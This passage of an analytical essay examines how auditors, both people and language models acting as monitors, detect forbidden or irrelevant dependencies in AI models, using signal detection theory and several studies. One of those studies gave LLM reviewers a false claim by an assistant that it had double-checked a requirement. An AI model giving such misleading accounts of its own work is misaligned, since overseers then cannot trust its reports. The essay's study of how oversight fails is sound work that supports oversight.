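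People in the review group found 23% of the errors on average, compared with 8% in the other group. They also reported about twice as many problems, 13.2 compared with 6.3. The extra reports can't explain the whole difference, because twice as many reports of the same quality would have found at most about 17% of the errors. The review group's reports were also more likely to identify a real error (18% compared with 12%).

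The review group spent more time on the task, so some of the benefit may have come from longer study rather than from the questions. Even with the review, people missed more than three quarters of the errors, even though they could understand the game and some of the errors were exaggerated to make them easier to notice. Khanna and colleagues think the two-hour sessions were too short.

An auditor could ask the same questions about each step of the lender's trace. At step 1, the agent should have planned to use current income. If the auditor wrote this down before reading the agent's summary, the mistake would be easier to see. The note would also show a second auditor which rule the first had in mind, as the experts' notes did for In and colleagues.

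The answers are still guesses about what would have happened. VibeTrace lets users return to an earlier step, correct the agent and continue from there, which comes close to the intervention in Zhang and colleagues' definition. The auditor could correct the plan at step 1 and let the agent finish, then restore the old plan and supply the payslip at step 3 instead. The auditor has to run the original and each changed version several times to compare them, as with a language model's single decisions.

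## How causal misjudgements change an audit's verdict

An audit ends in a verdict, such as whether a lender's model relies on a forbidden input like postcode. An auditor can misjudge part of the causal structure and still get the verdict right, for example by overlooking the model's use of savings but correctly finding that it uses postcodes. The verdict is at risk when the auditor misses a link from the forbidden input to the decision or infers one that doesn't exist.

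### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

Psychologists analyse decisions like this with signal detection theory. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who check AI systems for inaccurate or unfair outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) takes the same approach and notes that poor interfaces, too little time and lack of training can keep people from noticing the relevant cues.

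In an audit for a forbidden input, a hit is a report of a system that does use it, and a false alarm is a report of a system that doesn't. If H is the share of faulty systems that the auditor reports and F is the share of sound systems that the auditor reports, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(20%) is −0.84. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the auditor can tell faulty systems from sound ones, and is zero for someone who can't. The decision threshold, c, measures how much evidence the auditor wants before reporting a system. A negative c means the auditor reports readily.

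Suppose an auditor examines 100 credit models, of which 20 use postcodes although the rules forbid it. The auditor catches 60% of those 20 and wrongly flags 20% of the other 80. The auditor therefore flags 28 models, 12 of them correctly. The table compares this auditor with three others.

| Auditor | Faulty, reported | Faulty, cleared | Sound, reported | Correct share of reports | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
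| Original | 12 | 8 | 16 | 43% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Misses four more links | 8 | 12 | 16 | 33% | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Imagines eight more links | 12 | 8 | 24 | 33% | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Needs less evidence | 16 | 4 | 32 | 33% | 1.09 | −0.29 |

The other three auditors each get only a third of their reports right, but the consequences differ. Missed links leave 12 faulty models in use, while imagined links lead to accusations against 24 lenders who broke no rule. The last auditor finds four more faulty models than the original one but also makes 16 more false accusations, and is no better at telling faulty models from sound ones.

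Overall accuracy does not show these differences. The original auditor gives the right verdict on 76 of the 100 models, while someone who cleared them all without looking would be right on 80.

### People who don't mind an irrelevant input

In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) tested whether people object when an image classifier relies on something irrelevant. Their 59 participants, recruited through a German university, saw photographs of people near railway tracks. A simulated AI system classified each scene as dangerous or not, and five other photographs served as the explanation. The system had used a feature if all five photographs matched the original in that feature, but not if only two or three did.

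Participants rated how well the system had done its job in 128 trials, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Feature | Same in all five photographs | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| What the person was doing | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Ratings did not differ significantly between the same background and varied backgrounds. They should have been lower when the background stayed the same, because a system that relies on the background may fail in a new location. The two average ratings were within five points of each other for 40 participants, while 14 preferred the same background and 5 preferred a varied one. When the photographs varied in distance, the most relevant feature, ratings were significantly higher with the same background.

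An instruction video had warned all participants that too much similarity raises doubts about whether a system can recognise other images. The warning may have had some effect, but not enough to make people rate the system lower.

An auditor whose reports followed ratings like these would have a d′ of about zero. Of 28 reports on the 100 credit models, only five or six would be correct.

The experiment doesn't establish why people were indifferent. Müller and Klausing suggest that some participants may have answered an easier question, whether the features in the photographs mattered for danger, and so ignored the background. Others may have noticed the repetition and seen nothing wrong with it. That view has some basis, since the surroundings do help real train drivers judge danger, although the surroundings in these photographs differed only superficially.

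### Agreeing with a discriminatory model

*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) describes an experiment with a model that had a far more serious fault. Using only race and gender, the model predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam, the US licensing exam for lawyers, and that everyone else would pass. It was still 93.7% accurate because most candidates in the data had passed. A model that predicted a pass for everyone was slightly more accurate (94.8%).

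In an online study, 83 people each judged whether eight candidates would pass an exam. One group of 28 saw each candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note about where the model came from. Another 27 people also saw accuracy statistics. The remaining 28 saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and the real exam results of three similar candidates. The added information was accurate, but none showed which inputs the model used.

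People with the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for people with the least information. People with the least information rated the model's fairness across races at 3.9 on a seven-point scale, while the other two groups both rated it at 4.8. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics didn't differ significantly between groups.

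In written comments, 12 of the 28 people with the least information raised a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in the other groups. Nobody in any group correctly described how the model worked, though three people were partly right, for example by naming race together with family income. An auditor with such a suspicion might report the right model but get the details wrong, so the lender could refute them and keep the rule.

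The extra material clearly made people more favourable towards the model. It may also have made them worse at detecting discrimination, but this is less certain because no group judged a fair model. Without a false-alarm rate, we can't tell whether people complained less because they noticed less discrimination or because they wanted more evidence first. Agreement is also a poor measure of detection, since someone can think a model is unfair and still expect its prediction to be right.

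The additions were records and statistics that did not state why the model had predicted a pass or a fail, so they were more like a log than an explanation. The result is a reason to distrust a long file, but it doesn't show how people would have reacted to the sentence "the model predicted that he would fail because he is a Black man".

### Does seeing the model's workings help?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), an influential earlier study, tested whether people catch more mistakes when they can see how a model works. In four experiments, 3,800 lay people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. In the first experiment, the formula used either two or eight features.

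People who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's output best. They were no more likely than other participants to follow the model's predictions for ordinary apartments, although doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate.

The model overpriced the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see this in the formula corrected the price less than people who couldn't. This also happened in the second experiment, which used lower prices, and in the fourth. The published test statistics imply modest gaps of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations.

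Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. But the researchers themselves used the formula to work out for which apartments the model's predictions would be wrong. A visible formula may therefore help an auditor who is looking for such cases, but hinder someone who has to judge one case after another.

In a later study of a lending model, *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) found more encouraging results. They surveyed 818 people, mostly non-experts, and showed each of them the model's recommendations for seven loan applicants, with one of several types of chart. The model used age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. In a test set, it recommended loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women.

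In one comparison, half the people had to infer each input's effect from the shape of a graph, while the other half also saw the effect stated. Stating the effects raised comprehension by 0.68 standard deviations and perceived bias by 0.22. The comprehension questions asked what the chart showed while it was still on the screen, so part of the gain in comprehension came from the chart being easier to read.

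Kaufman and colleagues also included a fairer model for comparison, which the bar-exam experiment lacked. They constrained it to approve men and women, and older and younger people, at similar rates. With the same type of chart, people saw 0.33 standard deviations more bias in the unfair model.

If the ratings of both models followed bell curves of equal width, this would correspond to a d′ of 0.33. An auditor who wrongly flagged 20% of sound models would then catch only about 30% of faulty ones. Among the 100 credit models, the auditor would flag 22, 6 of them correctly. The estimate is rough because the real ratings didn't follow a bell curve and combined several questions, including whether the model left out inputs it should have used.

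Some participants called even the fairer model discriminatory because sex and age were among its inputs. A model can receive an input without using it, so an auditor who sees a postcode field on an application form could make the same mistake.

Professional knowledge may not be enough to spot a bad dependency. McKnight's Senior Living describes a trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues in which 457 clinicians diagnosed hospital patients who had breathing failure, sometimes with AI predictions. According to Healthcare Dive, a systematically biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and adding image-based explanations recovered only 2.3 points, which could have been due to chance. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients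 over 80. However, the clinicians' task was to diagnose patients, and people assigned to check the model might have paid more attention to the highlights.

### More suspicion without better detection

More material can also make a reviewer too suspicious. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied this in language models that check another AI system's work, with no human participants. Five models reviewed restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks, which produced 4,551 usable judgments. Each recommendation either met all of a user's requirements or broke exactly one, and whenever it broke one, a customer review that exposed the fault was available.

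Each recommendation came with one of four levels of explanation of how the assistant had reached it. The first level gave no explanation, the second gave a short summary, and the third went through each requirement in turn. The fourth added a claim that the assistant had double-checked one particular requirement, and this claim was false if the recommendation was faulty. The table shows the results when the customer reviews didn't name the restaurant they described.

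| Account | Faulty work rejected | Correct work rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with a claim of double-checking | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The longer accounts led the reviewers to reject much more correct work, but the accounts didn't lead them to accept faulty work. When the reviewers correctly flagged a faulty recommendation, they identified the requirement it had broken 98% of the time. False alarms rose sharply in three of the models. Qwen3-next-80b's rate rose from 58% to 96%, and it was almost as confident when it rejected correct work as when it accepted it. Two versions of Claude Opus changed little.

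Chen and colleagues conclude that the accounts moved the threshold and left sensitivity intact. The increase in false alarms is much better established than this interpretation of it, which depends on very few judgments. Hits were already near 100%, and d′ stayed level only because the last four or so misses, out of about 285 faulty recommendations, disappeared when the accounts became detailed. If those misses had remained, d′ would have dropped to about 1.9.

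Whether that increase matters depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Chen and colleagues calculate that, if half of all recommendations are faulty, the detailed account is worth having only if a miss is about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If only a fifth are faulty, as in the credit example, a miss would have to be about 60 times as bad, because there are more sound systems to flag by mistake.

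As a remedy, Chen and colleagues also tested labelling each customer review with the restaurant it described. Without labels, about 60% of the reasons reviewers gave for rejecting correct work were that they couldn't tell which restaurant the evidence concerned. With labels, no reviewer gave this reason, and Qwen3-next-80b's false alarms at the highest level of detail fell from 96% to 65%. Longer accounts still increased false alarms in the three susceptible models.

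With more material, the bar-exam participants became more accepting and the language models became more suspicious. The two tasks have too little in common to show that people and language models differ in this way. The language models were told to verify every claim, and a longer account contains more claims to verify.

### Seeing a dependency and objecting to it

An auditor who clears a faulty model may have failed to see that it uses postcodes, or may have seen this and decided that it was acceptable. If the auditor reports only dependencies they have seen, the hit rate is

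H = P(sees the link) × P(objects, given that they see it)

The original auditor's 60% hit rate could come from seeing 75% of the links and objecting to 80% of those. A display that revealed every link would then raise the hit rate to 80%, or 16 of the 20 faulty models. But the auditor could also have seen every link and objected to only 60% of them, in which case a better display would not raise the hit rate.

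In the bar-exam experiment, most people apparently missed the link, since nobody could describe it correctly. The railway ratings fit either account. Kaufman and colleagues provide some evidence that comprehension and perceived bias can change separately. Their change to a chart's design barely affected comprehension (0.07 standard deviations) but reduced perceived bias by 0.27.

People also saw 0.98 standard deviations less bias when the model's behaviour suited them. This group included people who expected the model to give them a loan and people who thought it would be right to refuse them one. The direction of causation is unclear, because people who already consider a model fair may be more willing to accept its refusals. Still, an auditor who would benefit from a lender's rule has reason to be careful when judging whether it is biased.

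An auditor can also accept a postcode rule by mistaking what changes the model's output for what causes people to default, as readers of counterfactual explanations did with salaries. Better charts won't correct that mistake. It would make more sense to list the forbidden inputs before the audit begins, then record separately whether the model uses one and whether any exception applies. None of these experiments tested that procedure.

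### Remedies that researchers have tried

In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate all 12 apartment prices before seeing the model. Those who then saw the formula corrected the overpriced apartment about as well as those who didn't, so the formula no longer did harm. This is encouraging for auditors who write down their own reading of a log before seeing an explanation, especially because people given explanations tend to neglect their observations. But the experiment didn't test this directly, because everyone made estimates first, and the researchers also shortened the training and dropped a step in which people had guessed the model's output.

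In the fourth experiment, 800 participants priced two apartments with strange layouts, and half of them saw a red message warning about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning led people to correct the model more. For one apartment, it also eliminated the gap between people who had the formula and people who didn't. A small gap remained for the other, stranger apartment, but it could be due to chance.

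The warning appeared only where the model was badly wrong, so the experiment can't show how often people would overrule a sound prediction after a needless warning. An auditor would also need a way to find the unusual cases. In the lender's log, a program could mark the mixed rows, where income and area conflict.

Testing a suspected dependency by intervention is a more direct way to catch imagined links. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, automates this in two stages. The first stage searches existing records for texts that contain a suspicious feature but whose correct label differs from the one associated with it. If the classifier still gives the associated label significantly more often than when the feature is absent, the second stage tests the feature with altered texts.

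For the credit model, the screen would measure how often the model would decline people who repaid their loans in an earlier period. Suppose it would decline 30 of 100 of these people from area B and 15 of 100 from area A. The difference has a z value of 2.5, so area passes the screen. But a model that used only income could produce the same figures if people in area B earn less. A second stage that changed only the area would reveal this.

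The screen can also cause missed links, because features that fail it never reach the second stage. If the people from area B who repaid happened to earn more than those from area A, their higher incomes could hide a penalty for living in area B.

The same limitation applies to an auditor who tests only the models they already suspect. Suppose an intervention confirms 95% of real links and 5% of imagined ones. If the original auditor ran it on the 28 reported models, about 12 reports would remain, 11 of them correct, but the 8 faulty models the auditor had cleared would stay cleared. Running it on all 100 models would produce about 23 reports, 19 of them correct.

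The forbidden input is therefore worth testing in every system, whatever the log or the explanation suggests. Testing matters most when the only explanation is a model's written reasoning, because readers were barely better than chance at telling which of its sentences affected later ones. The test needs several kinds of applicant, because a change of area may affect only some of them.
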